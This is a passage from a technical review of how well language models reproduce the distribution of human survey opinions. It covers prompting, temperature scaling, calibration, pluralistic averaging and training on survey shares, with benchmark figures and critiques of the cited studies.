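The best scores are still not very good. Meister and colleagues paid crowd workers to estimate the same shares for OpinionQA and the books. The workers' average distance was 0.250, compared with 0.204 for GPT-4's written percentages. Meister and colleagues find GPT-4's lead over the workers unimpressive, because people are known to be poor at guessing what supporters of the opposing party think, and nobody would base a survey on such guesses.

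Naming a group in the prompt can also produce stereotyped answers. When the models answered as Democrats, they said "very unlikely to read" 13% of the time and "very likely" 25% of the time, compared with 33% and 12% for real Democrats. Adding the five examples of real survey data reduced this error considerably, which suggests that the models lacked information about the group as well as a way to express it.

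### Do newer models still have the gap?

The closest follow-up is *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (Jang, Kim and Lee, 2026), although it mostly tests GPT-4o, a 2024 model. They gave the model descriptions of 100 people and had it answer 100 OpinionQA questions as each of them. The combined answers had a distance of 0.46 from the Pew results. When the model instead stated the share of people choosing each answer to a question in one reply, the distance was 0.22.

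The simulated people were too consistent. When Jang and colleagues put the same question to the same described person 50 times, the answer never changed for 57% of person-question pairs. Shuffling the options and rephrasing the question between calls cut the error by 21%, but it was still well above the error of the stated shares. Stating the shares also remained more accurate when the descriptions were drawn from the actual Pew respondents.

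GPT-4o failed in the same way on invented targets. When prompted to answer A 70% of the time and B 30%, it answered A in all 200 separate replies. Reversing the shares changed the answer to B, so the instruction only determined which single answer the model gave. Asked for a random whole number from 1 to 100, it gave 42 in 78% of replies. Jang and colleagues tried warnings about the bias, worked examples and step-by-step reasoning, but the average distance never fell below 0.43. When the model wrote out percentages instead, the distance on the same targets was 0.03, but the prompts specified the shares, so the model had little to do but repeat them. The survey result is better evidence that a model can supply shares of its own.

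The evidence for more recent models is less direct. *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players* (2026), whose tests include DeepSeek-V3.2 and Kimi-K2, asked models for text containing people's heights with a standard deviation of 10 cm. Every model produced a standard deviation of only about 1 to 6 cm. *Bias Cascade* (2026) compares how well models judge the known effects of social experiments with how well those effects reappear when the models simulate the participants. GLM-5.3, the best model overall, scored 0.847 on judgment and 0.453 on simulation, and every other model tested also scored higher on judgment. These scores measure experimental effects, not answer shares, so they can't be compared with the survey figures, but they make it unlikely that the problem disappeared after the 2024 models.

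### Drawing with an outside random generator

If a model can estimate the share of people who hold each view but can't sample answers in those proportions, ordinary software can do the sampling. Suppose the model estimates that 60% of a town's residents want a street closed to cars and 40% want it open. The software generates a random number between 0 and 1, picks "close it" if the number is below 0.6, and picks "keep it open" otherwise. Over a thousand draws, "close it" will come up about 600 times.

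This division of labour suits the models' abilities. According to *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* (2026), frontier models can convert samples they are given from one standard distribution into samples from another, which is a deterministic task, but they fail when they have to produce the random numbers themselves.

Predicting a survey hardly requires drawing individual answers, because the predicted percentages are already the result. Draws are useful for creating a set of simulated respondents, but drawing each answer separately loses any correlation between a respondent's answers. Suppose 60% of residents want the street closed and 60% want more bus lanes. Independent draws would give both views to 36% of the simulated residents, even if the same 60% hold both in the real town. Any analysis of how the views go together would then be wrong, even though each percentage was right.

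An open conversation is harder still. A person or program has to recognize that people disagree on a question and list their positions before one can be drawn. The model must then write a convincing reply from that position. If the user asks a follow-up question, the software has to keep the same position, or the assistant may change sides. A long answer about the street would also take positions on cost, safety and access, and separate draws for each could contradict one another. None of the experiments above tests such a system.

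Every error in the stated shares also carries over to the draws. If the total variation distance is 0.22, 22% of the answers would have to change to match the population, even with a perfect random generator.

### Asking for several answers with probabilities

*Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea of stating a distribution to open text. For example, the user asks the model for five jokes about coffee and the probability of each, rather than for one joke. The model writes the options itself, so nobody has to list them in advance.

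Zhang and colleagues trace the uniform results of a direct request to the people who compare responses for preference training. Psychologists have found that people like text that is familiar and easy to process. Zhang and colleagues looked for this *typicality bias* in HelpSteer, a dataset of rated responses, using 6,874 pairs in which both responses had the same rating for correctness. Raters tended to judge a response more helpful if a model without post-training gave it a higher probability.

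Suppose this bias adds $\alpha \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$ to the score of each answer. The optimum of the KL-penalised objective then becomes

$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{\,1 + \alpha/\lambda}\, \exp\!\left(\frac{r_{\text{true}}(y)}{\lambda}\right),$$

where $r_{\text{true}}$ is the score without the bias. Take two equally good answers that the reference model gives 60% and 40% of the time. With unbiased scores, training would preserve that split. With $\alpha$ and $\lambda$ both at 0.5, the exponent is 2 and the split becomes 69/31, so the more familiar answer gains although it is no better.

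Zhang and colleagues argue that asking for a distribution avoids this, because the most typical response to such a request is itself varied. They had Claude 4 Sonnet list US states with probabilities. Averaged over ten attempts, its figures were close to how often the state names occur in a large collection of training text (KL divergence 0.12). In creative writing, the method produced 1.6 to 2.1 times the diversity of a direct request and recovered 66.8% of the base model's diversity.

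Some of this benefit may come from asking for more than one answer. In *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026), Verbalized Sampling did about as well as a plain request for all possible answers. On simple questions with many answers, 100 answers from GPT-4o reached 87% coverage with the original Verbalized Sampling wording moved into the user's prompt, and 93% with the plain request. *Generative Monoculture in Large Language Models* gives more reason to doubt prompting in general, since it found that changing prompts and sampling settings did not sufficiently widen the range of book reviews or code.

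The larger problem for distributional alignment is the target, because how often an opinion appears in text is not the share of people who hold it. Some people write far more than others, and some views attract more writing. A prompt can name a reference population, but the method then amounts to asking for a verbalised distribution. Jang and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between the two methods on their 100 survey questions.

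### Temperature scaling

Another approach leaves the prompt alone and rescales the model's probabilities. *Temperature scaling* replaces each probability $p_i$ with

$$\frac{p_i^{1/\tau}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/\tau}},$$

which is the same operation as changing the sampling temperature, except that the developer chooses $\tau$ to fit known answer shares. It can help a great deal when a model ranks the options correctly and is merely overconfident. In Meister and colleagues' benchmark, it reduced GPT-4's distance from 0.550 to 0.273 and GPT-3.5's from 0.455 to 0.296. Llama 3 barely improved, from 0.495 to 0.469. Even these results are optimistic, because the researchers chose each temperature using the true shares that they then scored the model against.

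Changing the temperature cannot correct a wrong ranking, because an option that starts out more probable than another stays more probable at every finite temperature above zero. In the earlier invented question about car-free streets, people split 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Suppose a model gives those answers probabilities of 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2. The most popular human answer is the model's least probable one, so no temperature can raise it above a third. The developer gets closest by raising the temperature without limit, but that produces an even split, which requires no model and is still 0.17 away from the human distribution.

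Even if a model ranks the answers correctly, one temperature may not fit every question. Suppose people split 60/40 on two questions, and the model splits 90/10 on one and 99/1 on the other. Matching people's answers takes a temperature of about 5.4 on the first question and 11.3 on the second. The required temperature can also exceed the maximum of 2 that GPT-4o's interface allows. On some of Jang and colleagues' targets, the raw scores of GPT-4o's top two options differed by more than 14. With a gap of 14, a 70/30 split would take a temperature of about 16.5. At 2, the less likely answer would appear about once in 1,100 replies.

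In conversation, the temperature applies to every token, so a setting high enough to balance the opinions would also make the wording incoherent. Some models need a lower temperature instead. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that a model's outputs can be more varied than the target, depending on the model and the dataset.

### Learning a correction from survey data

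In *Beyond Sociodemographic Prompting*, Kambhatla, Gautam and colleagues (2025) use a more flexible correction called *supervised calibration*, which leaves the language model unchanged. They fit a regression that predicts the human share for an answer option from the model's share, then rescale the predictions for each question to sum to one.

They tested 15 models on 92 questions from OpinionQA, the World Values Survey and the Wellcome Global Monitor, an international survey about science and health. Their score is based on Wasserstein distance and runs up to 100 (higher is better), so it is not comparable with the total variation figures above. Calibration improved the score in 94.8% of settings and by 16.3% on average. For the five main models, it raised the average score for written percentages from 80.1 to 85.1 when the prompt named no group. For shares counted from five sampled answers,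 it raised the average from 64.0 to 84.6. Naming a demographic group in the prompt raised the score for written percentages only from 80.1 to 81.1.

About five survey questions with known shares were usually enough for the correction. A regression fitted on two of the surveys also improved most results on the third. Giving the model the same five examples in its prompt helped too, but less consistently.

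These gains are probably weaker evidence about the models than they seem. The regression's only input is the model's number for an option, so it can't distinguish questions the model gets right from those it gets wrong. If the numbers carry little information, the safest prediction is nearly the same share for every option. That seems to have happened on the World Values Survey. With prompts that named no group, nine of the fifteen calibrated scores for the main models were exactly 80.3, across four models and all three ways of obtaining the shares. We would expect identical scores if the regression had returned an even split regardless of the models' numbers. The main results don't include an even split for comparison, so it is unclear how much of the 16.3% comes from just making the shares more even.

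A single correction also improves the match for some groups and worsens it for others. When Llama 3.2 90B wrote the percentages, calibration raised the score for Central Africa from 71.2 to 81.2 but lowered the score for Australia and New Zealand from 94.7 to 83.5. Kambhatla and colleagues found that calibration tended to improve poor matches but could worsen very good ones.

They also compared OLMo-2's post-training stages. OLMo-2 is an earlier version of the open model family in which researchers traced the loss of diversity. Without calibration, post-training made the written percentages less accurate on two of the surveys and more accurate on the World Values Survey. With calibration, scores on the two surveys where accuracy had fallen stayed roughly level across stages.

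Sampling in the same model family got steadily worse. Jang and colleagues measured how far OLMo-2's separate answers were from five specified distributions, and the average distance rose at every stage:

| Base model | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.236 | 0.321 | 0.411 | 0.442 |

They also varied how much of the post-training change they applied. Adding only part of the difference between the base and fine-tuned models' weights reduced the error, and adding 125% of it increased the error. More training on ordinary data did not have this effect. Qwen2.5-Coder, which was built by continuing to pretrain the Qwen2.5 base model, sampled about as well as the base model (0.168 against 0.203), while the version trained to follow instructions scored 0.540. Together, the two studies suggest that post-training damages a model's sampling more reliably than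 its ability to state shares. However, the studies used different tests, and five invented distributions are limited evidence for a claim about opinions.

### Averaging over simulated groups

A model that gives one answer per prompt can produce a spread of answers if the prompts differ enough. *Modular Pluralism*, a 2024 method by Feng and colleagues, used language models fine-tuned on text from different communities. Each model produced a distribution over the options, and the method averaged these distributions with equal weight. This captured differences between communities but gave each community only one distribution.

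*Demographic Pluralism* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) replaces the fine-tuned models with prompts and needs no survey answers. For each question and country, a model picks relevant traits such as religion or education, with age and gender always included. The method combines these traits into groups and uses public statistics to estimate each group's size. A model then writes several perspectives for each group and gives probabilities for the answer options from each perspective. The method averages these probabilities within each group and then across groups.

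Wu and colleagues tested it on 28,763 pairs of question and country from GlobalOpinionQA. The table shows the Jensen-Shannon distance (lower is better).

| | Mistral-7B | Phi-3.5 | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naming only the country | 0.322 | 0.418 | 0.391 | 0.408 |
| Modular Pluralism | 0.329 | 0.337 | 0.355 | 0.337 |
| Demographic Pluralism | 0.287 | 0.267 | 0.268 | 0.276 |

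Demographic Pluralism reduced the distance by 8.4 to 26.4% compared with Modular Pluralism, a range that includes a separate test on health and environment questions. Its advantage over a prompt that names only the country is harder to interpret. Wu and colleagues read the token probabilities at a temperature of 0.1, which turns a 60/40 split into about 98/2, and then discarded the least likely options. A single prompt therefore gives a near-certain answer, whatever spread the model originally gave. A method that averages dozens of such answers recovers some spread just by averaging.

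The demographic groups also seem to help, since removing them while keeping multiple perspectives generally made the match worse. Variety within groups mattered too. Wu and colleagues tested this with Qwen2.5-7B on questions for which they could reconstruct the answers of specific groups. Using several perspectives per group gave a distance of 0.267 from those groups' real answers, compared with 0.381 for one perspective per group.

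Counting every group equally worked better than weighting groups by their share of the population, even though a population's answer shares are by definition a weighted average of its groups' shares. Wu and colleagues found that the method made larger errors on larger groups, so giving those groups less weight happened to help. A developer cannot rely on that pattern elsewhere. The results also depend on the model. On held-out questions, fine-tuning on survey shares did better than Demographic Pluralism with Mistral-7B (0.217 against 0.292) but worse with the other three models.

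### What training would have to add

Prompting and rescaling leave two errors that training could in principle reduce. A model often misstates the share of people who hold each view, and even when it states the shares correctly, its own answers don't follow them. Training on survey data can address the first error by giving the model information it lacks about how populations answer each question. Adjusting the temperature or fitting a regression to the model's outputs can't supply that information.

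To reduce the second error, the model only has to give the right probabilities at the point where the answers diverge, because sampling supplies the randomness. Base models come closer to this than assistants do. In the three model families that Jang and colleagues compared, the average distance from the specified distributions was about 0.2 for base models and 0.34 to 0.54 after post-training. The task is harder for models that reason in writing before they answer, because the reasoning may settle the choice before the answer begins, in which case the variation has to arise in the reasoning.

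A developer could train a model to sample views in the shares it can already state for a population, but the model would then reproduce any errors in those shares. An assistant would also have to express the right mix of views in ordinary prose, when answering questions where nobody has listed the options or named a population.

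## How well does training on survey answers work, and does it carry over?

Surveys provide a target distribution of views, which ordinary post-training lacks. For the town that splits 60/40 over closing a street to cars, a developer can use a loss that penalises the model for departing from those shares. Most of this work dates from 2025 and 2026, and most of it aims to predict survey results. The trained models predict answers to new questions better than models that are only prompted. The improvement is smaller when the new questions have little in common with the training data, and there is hardly any evidence that it carries over to an assistant's ordinary replies.

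### A loss with the right minimum

Let $h_i$ be the share of people who chose option $i$, and $p_i$ the probability that the model gives to that option's letter, rescaled so that the options sum to one. The *cross-entropy* loss is

$$L = -\sum_i h_i \log p_i.$$

For our residents, a model that splits 90/10 has a loss of 0.98, a model that splits 60/40 has a loss of 0.67, and a model that always answers "close it" has an infinite loss. No split does better than 60/40, because the loss is also equal to

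$$L = -\sum_i h_i \log h_i + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(h \,\|\, p).$$

The first term depends only on the people, so minimising cross-entropy is equivalent to minimising the KL divergence from humans to model. That divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when $p = h$. Cross-entropy is therefore a *proper scoring rule*, a loss whose expected value is lowest when the predicted probabilities equal the true ones.

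The model computes its probabilities from a raw score for each option, the *logit* $z_i$, as $p_i = e^{z_i} / \sum_j e^{z_j}$. Substituting this into the loss, and using the fact that the human shares sum to one, gives $L = \log \sum_j e^{z_j} - \sum_i h_i z_i$. The gradient is then

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_i} = p_i - h_i,$$

the model's share minus the human share. A model at 90/10 has a gradient of +0.3 for "close it" and −0.3 for "keep it open". Training moves each logit against its gradient, so the first falls and the second rises. The push weakens as the model approaches 60/40 and stops there, whereas a fixed reward for each answer would keep pushing.

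A developer can also train on respondents one at a time, with a loss of $-\log p$ for the answer each person gave. With the model at 90/10, a resident who wants the street closed contributes a gradient of −0.1 for "close it", and one who wants it open contributes +0.9. The average over the town is 0.6 × (−0.1) + 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.3, as before. Training on individual answers makes the steps noisier but has the same target in expectation. Training on the majority answer alone has a different target, 100/0. Its gradient for "close it" at 90/10 is always −0.1, which pushes the model toward 100%.

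Suh and colleagues compared these options on Llama 2 7B. The table shows the Wasserstein distance from the survey results (lower is better) on questions from OpinionQA and from the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey.

| Training target | OpinionQA | General Social Survey |
|---|---|---|
| None (prompt only) | 0.173 | 0.206 |
| Majority answer | 0.163 | 0.178 |
| 50 copies of each question, answers in proportion | 0.110 | 0.130 |
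| 100 copies, answers in proportion | 0.107 | 0.123 |
| Exact shares | 0.106 | 0.121 |

Training on the majority answer captured only a small part of the available improvement. Training on copies of each question, with answers in proportion to the survey shares, did nearly as well as training on the exact shares, as expected from the algebra. Rounding could explain the difference, although Suh and colleagues argue that it is too large for that. They put the rounding error with 50 copies at about 0.01 per share, and the two methods' distances from the survey answers differ by at most 0.009. The main advantage of exact shares is that they take less compute, because each question has to appear only once.

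*Specializing Large Language Models to Simulate Survey Response Distributions for Global Populations* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that a KL loss clearly beat cross-entropy when models were trained on country-level survey answers, with a similarity score of 0.881 against 0.809 on one test. The algebra also casts doubt on this result, because the two losses have identical gradients if they use the same human shares. The gap must therefore come from another difference between the runs, such as a cross-entropy target with only one answer per question.

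### How much better are the predictions for new questions?

The largest of these studies uses SubPOP, a dataset that Suh and colleagues built from 3,362 survey questions. It has about 70,000 entries, each giving the share of one group that chose each answer to a question. The training set has 3,229 questions from Pew's American Trends Panel and excludes the polls in OpinionQA. Each prompt names one of 22 groups, such as Southerners, Hindus or people who earn less than $30,000. The loss compares the model's probabilities for the answer letters with that group's shares. Suh and colleagues used LoRA, which keeps the model's original weights fixed and learns a small addition to them.

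The researchers tested the trained models on about 500 contentious questions from OpinionQA and on 133 questions from the General Social Survey, which a different organisation runs. An even split over the options scores 0.178 on the first test and 0.208 on the second. To find the lowest score they could reasonably expect, they resampled the human respondents and measured the distance between the two samples, which was 0.031 on the first test and 0.033 on the second. The table compares the trained models with the best result from any prompt.

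| | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 13B | Mistral 7B | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpinionQA, best prompt | 0.173 | 0.170 | 0.153 | 0.138 |
| OpinionQA, trained | 0.106 | 0.102 | 0.096 | 0.094 |
| General Social Survey, best prompt | 0.206 | 0.194 | 0.175 | 0.160 |
| General Social Survey, trained | 0.121 | 0.113 | 0.115 | 0.096 |

Training reduced the distance by 32 to 40% on OpinionQA and by 34 to 42% on the General Social Survey. Suh and colleagues' headline figure is "up to 46%", which is hard to reconcile with these numbers. The improvement is large, particularly for Llama 2 7B, which barely beat an even split when only prompted. The remaining distance is about three to four times what sampling error would produce.

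The amount of training data seems to matter more than model size. After training, the 70-billion-parameter model was only slightly ahead of Mistral 7B on OpinionQA. A random quarter of the data produced 72 to 78% of the full improvement, and the score kept improving slowly as more data was added. Suh and colleagues extrapolate that 25 times as much data would bring Mistral 7B's score down to 0.07. But they tested only a fourfold range of dataset sizes, and 25 times as much data would mean about 80,000 questions if the number of groups stayed the same.

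Cao and colleagues trained on much less data, with 150 questions and 46 countries from the World Values Survey. They tested seven models on countries and questions left out of training. Their score is one minus the Jensen-Shannon divergence, so higher is better. The table shows scores for two versions of Llama 3 8B on African countries, none of which were in the training data.

| | Familiar questions, before | Familiar questions, after | New questions, before | New questions, after |
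|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.768 | 0.858 | 0.759 | 0.773 |
| Instruct model | 0.650 | 0.881 | 0.589 | 0.783 |

Both models improved a lot on questions they had seen in training, because they had learned how people in other countries answer them. On new questions, the base model gained only 0.014. The Instruct model, which had been post-trained, gained 0.194 but finished at almost the same level as the base model. Most of its gain therefore brought it up to where the base model had started, probably by making it less overconfident.

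Cao and colleagues found that new questions were harder than new countries for their Llama and Vicuna models. They conclude that this is true of every model, but their three Qwen models, which learned from the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, did about as well on new questions as on familiar ones. The trained models had also learned something about the letters that label the answer options. When the researchers shuffled the options, the Instruct model's score on familiar questions in Africa fell from 0.881 to 0.820, losing about a quarter of its gain from training.

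SubPOP has over twenty times as many training questions, which is the most likely reason its base models improved so much more on new questions. The two studies also differ in their countries, groups and measures, so comparing them can't confirm this.

The results in *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (Jo, 2026) suggest that roughly half of the improvement comes from correcting overconfidence. Jo trained Llama 3.2 1B Instruct, a very small assistant, on 70% of OpinionQA and used 15% for validation and 15% for testing. Training lowered the average Wasserstein distance from 0.22 to 0.13 on the test questions. Correcting only the overconfidence, by dividing the logits by one temperature for all questions, lowered it to 0.17. The 0.22 and 0.17 are averages over the whole dataset, but Jo split the questions at random, so the test questions should not differ much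 from the rest.

A single number accounted for more than half of the improvement (0.05 out of 0.09), with no information about any particular question. Training added the rest and came close to the 0.11 that Jo got by fitting a separate temperature to the true answers for every question. But the random split makes this an easy test, because most test questions will have had related questions from the same poll in the training data.

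### New groups and new countries

SubPOP's training data contain no age groups, but training on them also improved the models' predictions of how different age groups answer. Suh and colleagues measured how much of the gap between the prompted model's score and the sampling floor was closed by training. For Llama 2 7B, training closed an average of 46.7% of the gap for the 22 training groups and 44.7% for the four age groups. The improvement was fairly even across the training groups, ranging from 38% to 54%, perhaps because each group had the same number of training examples.

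The groups are "unseen" only in a weak sense, because they overlap with the groups used in training. A 70-year-old Southern Republican's answers, for example, counted toward the training shares for Southerners and Republicans, even though the model never saw the shares for people over 65. A model could also improve on every group by predicting the national average and ignoring the group's name.

Suh and colleagues tested whether the trained model used the name of the group by naming one group in the prompt and comparing the prediction with another group's real answers. Real groups disagree more when their levels of education are further apart. The trained model's predictions followed a similar pattern across six levels of education, although its training data included only two of them. The untrained model's predictions did not follow this pattern. The trained model was therefore using the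 name of the group, at least for the traits they examined.

Cao and colleagues ran a control experiment to estimate how much of the improvement depends on which country is named. They replaced the country in each test prompt with another chosen at random. The table shows the similarity score averaged over the seven models and all the tests.

| | Correct country | Random country |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.707 | 0.702 |
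| After training | 0.816 | 0.789 |

When the prompt named the wrong country, the trained models kept about three quarters of their gain over the untrained ones. They mostly learned how people tend to answer, and learned comparatively little about how countries differ. Cao and colleagues emphasize the differences between countries more, citing an average drop of 16.7% when the country is wrong, but their table shows a drop of about 3%, from 0.816 to 0.789.

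Even a perfect model would keep some of its score after the swap, since many countries answer many questions similarly. But the trained models' predictions also varied less between countries than the real answers did. This matters to anyone who runs an international survey to find those differences. Cao and colleagues advise caution about using such models in place of surveys for now.

### Do the gains come from overlap between surveys?

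Pollsters ask about the same subjects year after year, so a model could do well on a test question because its training data included a nearly identical one. Suh and colleagues looked for such pairs by comparing *embeddings*, numerical representations of the questions' meaning. They found that a similarity threshold of 0.87 was low enough to catch every pair with identical meaning. In describing this check, they don't mention removing the matching questions, so some of the OpinionQA result may come from duplicates.

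Near-copies of questions are unlikely to explain most of the improvement. The General Social Survey has different authors and respondents, and the models improved on it by about as much as on OpinionQA. Suh and colleagues also gave untrained models the five most similar training questions with their real answer shares. If near-copies were enough, this should have worked well, but for most models it did no better than naming the group alone. This second result is weaker evidence because the models had to write their predictions in a strict data format, which may have lowered their scores.

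Overlap in subject matter is harder to rule out. Both surveys ask Americans about long-standing controversies, and a model trained on Republicans' answers to ten questions on immigration can predict their answer to an eleventh fairly well. *LLMs as survey respondents* (2026) compared three recent language models, including GPT 5.6 Luna, with simple methods that predict responses from the similarity between questions, and the language models were not always more accurate. That paper's surveys covered narrow subjects, and the results varied between them. Cao and colleagues included a nearest-neighbour baseline, which generally did worse than training. Suh and colleagues' main comparison has no such baseline, so it is unclear how much their models improve on a lookup of similar questions.

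Jo tested transfer between topics by training a model on one topic at a time and testing it on the others. The eight topics included religion, gender, politics and the environment. Training on one topic improved the match on another for every pair but one. The gains were largest when the model was trained on COVID or politics and tested on trust in institutions, and when it was trained on technology companies and tested on the culture around technology.

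Jo concludes that transfer depends on how closely the topics are related, and the pattern of the largest gains fits that. A simpler explanation for the near-universal improvement is that training on any topic teaches an overconfident model to spread its probabilities, which by itself helps on every topic. The experiment can't separate this effect from transfer between related topics, because Jo compared the trained models with the original model and not with a version of it set to the best single temperature.

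The same problem affects Cao and colleagues' test on a different survey, Pew's Global Attitudes, where the model that started worst again gained the most. On one set of countries, Llama 3 Instruct improved from 0.617 to 0.767, while Vicuna 7B rose only from 0.690 to 0.725.

The objection is wrong about exact copies and probably right about related subjects. This matters a great deal for an issue that has only just arisen, but hardly at all for a pollster with a new question about gun control, because such a model should draw on related questions. None of these studies restricts its test to issues that people began to discuss after the model's pretraining, so they give little indication of how well the method would work on such issues.

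### When a small sample already exists

A pollster may have a few thousand answers to a question and want better estimates for small groups. Training a model on that sample is of limited help because the loss is lowest when the model reproduces the sample's shares, including their errors. If a group's real split is 60/40 and the sample includes 12 of its members, the observed share has a standard error of 14 percentage points, and so does the model's target.

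Huang, Li and Shao (2025), in *Distribution Shift Alignment Helps LLMs Simulate Survey Response Distributions*, showed this by adding the raw sample as a baseline. They took 20 questions from each of five large surveys, drew between 1,000 and 4,000 respondents, and grouped them by their answers to five or six background questions. They treated the full survey as the truth. The table shows the average Wasserstein distance.

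| | Qwen3 4B | Qwen3 32B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw sample, no model | 0.135 | 0.135 | 0.135 |
| Ordinary training on shares | 0.121 | 0.119 | 0.139 |
| Distribution Shift Alignment | 0.106 | 0.103 | 0.113 |

Ordinary training on the sample's answer shares gave slightly better estimates than the sample itself for two models and slightly worse ones for the third. Across the surveys, it was closer to the truth than the raw sample for only 48 to 63% of groups.

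*Distribution Shift Alignment* adds a second stage of training. Suppose the sample has many young women in cities but only a dozen in the countryside. After the first stage, the method estimates how answers typically shift between city and countryside. It does this by taking every pair of groups that differ only in where they live and comparing their answers at the same percentiles, such as the tenth or fiftieth. It then applies the typical shift to the prediction for young women in cities, and trains the prediction for those in the countryside toward the result. The shift is less noisy than a dozen answers because it comes from many pairs.

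The method was more accurate than the raw sample for 94 to 99% of groups, and Huang and colleagues estimate that it needs 53 to 69% fewer respondents for similar accuracy. When they trained on Cao and colleagues' data instead, it also helped with questions the model had not seen, where Qwen3 4B's distance fell from 0.073 with ordinary training to 0.058 with the method. The improvement for new countries was smaller (0.076 to 0.067).

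The theory behind the second stage assumes that background traits are independent and that changing one has the same effect whatever the others are. These assumptions are often false. For example, living in the country may affect the views of young and old people differently. The method still worked on real surveys, where traits are correlated. It is unclear, though, whether the method needs a language model. Statisticians have long used regressions to improve estimates for small groups with data from larger ones, and Huang and colleagues did not include a regression among their baselines.

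Other work suggests that such a baseline could be strong. *Learning from Convenience Samples* (2025) fine-tuned language models to predict voting choices from incomplete or biased samples. In one condition, a standard classifier for tabular data did about as well as the fine-tuned model. When the sample had too many non-voters and only 2% of participants were available for training, both methods predicted too many non-voters. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) reports that none of four prompted language models beat a simple demographic lookup at predicting individual answers. The best one tied with it on the General Social Survey, and all of them were at least 13.9 percentage points behind on the World Values Survey when they gave a single answer. Those models had no survey training, so the result is not evidence against training, but it does show that beating a prompted model is a low standard.

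### Training on many kinds of distributions

If survey training teaches a model mainly about opinions on familiar subjects, training on more varied data might teach it to match distributions in general. *Spectrum Tuning* (Sorensen, Newman and colleagues, 2025) collected more than 90 tasks from over 40 sources for this purpose. The tasks include opinions, people's ratings of chatbot replies, poems in a given format and random draws from numerical distributions.

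A training example starts with a description of the task, followed by several outputs in random order. For instance, it might describe a survey respondent and then list that person's answers to a series of questions. The loss is computed only on the outputs. For the first output, the model has only the description, so the loss is lowest when its probabilities match the distribution of likely outputs. For later outputs, it can also use the earlier ones to narrow the possibilities. Each output is an individual sample, so the method relies on the equivalence between training on single answers and training on the share of each answer. Sorensen and colleagues go through the data only once, because that equivalence can fail when a model sees the same samples repeatedly and memorises them.

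They trained three base models of 8 to 14 billion parameters and tested them on seven datasets from sources that were not in the training data. Out of 21 comparisons with the original base models, Spectrum Tuning gave a better match in 10, made no significant difference in 10 and gave a worse match in one. On GlobalOpinionQA, the Jensen-Shannon divergence (lower is better) was as follows:

| | Gemma 3 12B | Qwen3 14B | Llama 3.1 8B |
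|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.094 | 0.088 | 0.108 |
| The developer's instruction-tuned model | 0.270 | 0.274 | 0.163 |
| Spectrum Tuning | 0.077 | 0.090 | 0.091 |

Models trained with Spectrum Tuning score somewhat better than base models and much better than ordinary assistants. These scores count only the probability on valid answers, which favours the base models because they put about half of their probability on invalid answers, compared with less than a tenth after Spectrum Tuning.

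Sorensen and colleagues believe their method, Spectrum Tuning, is the first to improve on base models' distributional alignment for unseen datasets, but Suh and colleagues arguably did so earlier, when they trained base models on Pew's polls and tested them on the General Social Survey. Spectrum Tuning adds transfer between more distant kinds of data. In one test, models had to give the probability of drawing each kind of item from an urn, and Llama's divergence fell from 0.124 to 0.032.

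The result depends on both the quantity of training data and the variety of acceptable outputs in it. Training on about 39,000 sequences reduced the average divergence over the seven datasets from 0.083 for the base models to 0.069. Training on a tenth of the data brought no improvement, with a divergence of 0.086. Training on an equally small set of tasks with one correct answer each made the match worse, with a divergence of 0.111.

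The variation most relevant to assistants started from the instruction-tuned models instead of the base models. Their average divergence fell from 0.228 to 0.069, the same level that models trained from the base version reached. The damage post-training does to a model's match with human views therefore seems reversible. But this training replaced the chat format with descriptions, inputs and outputs, and in the standard version, the models' general abilities were close to those of a base model and below those of an assistant. Sorensen and colleagues suggest that matching human views and working well as an assistant may conflict so deeply that developers will need a separate model for each.

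### From letters to words

Jo moved closer to ordinary language by using questions from the game show *Family Feud*, which asks 100 people for short answers to prompts such as "Besides books, name something people read." For that prompt, 49 people said magazines, 43 said newspapers and the rest gave rarer answers, such as road signs.

The loss has to change because an answer can contain several tokens. Jo arranged the answers to each question as a tree. Suppose 30 people say "umbrella", 20 say "umpire" and 50 say "hat", and the first two answers both begin with the token "um". The target for the first token is 50% "um" and 50% "hat". After "um", the target is 60% for the rest of "umbrella" and 40% for the rest of "umpire". The loss applies cross-entropy at each branch, so it is lowest when the model matches the human proportions at every branch, and therefore for whole answers. Jo gave extra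 weight to the first token because it determines which branches the model can reach.

To test the result, Jo sampled 100 answers per question, grouped those with similar meanings and compared each group's probability with the share of people who gave that answer. After training, the average total variation distance was 0.60 on training questions and 0.67 on test questions. The test figure was only 0.07 better than the original model's. Before training, none of the model's answers matched a human one on about 30% of questions. After training, this was still true of 20% of test questions.

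A distance of 0.67 is a poor match, and there are several possible reasons for it. The model has only a billion parameters, and Jo could train on only 10% of the questions. The sampling method allowed just six candidates for each token, and automatic grouping can treat two phrasings of the same answer as different. The model also scored poorly on the training questions, which suggests that limited data was not the only problem.

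Jo also tested the trained models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Training on OpinionQA made the model less accurate and less certain on almost all of the 15 topics shown, whereas training on *Family Feud* made it more accurate and more certain. Jo suggests that OpinionQA did harm because it has the same format as MMLU. A model that learns to spread its probability over the letters A to D may keep doing so when only one of them is correct.

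In free conversation, the pattern was reversed. Jo asked each model eight simple questions 100 times and noticed no difference after training on OpinionQA. The model trained on *Family Feud* gave shorter replies and lost much of its ability to write creatively. It cut off about one story in three, and its jokes were more varied than before but lacked punchlines. The model probably learned to stop early because every training example ended after a word or two.

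This is a workshop paper by one researcher on one very small model, trained with up to 50 passes through the data. Larger models might degrade less, and Jo did not try the obvious remedy of mixing in ordinary examples of stories and conversation. The findings are more useful as a list of things to check than as an estimate of how much harm distributional training does. Sorensen and colleagues used larger models and more varied data, and found general abilities similar to those of the base models.

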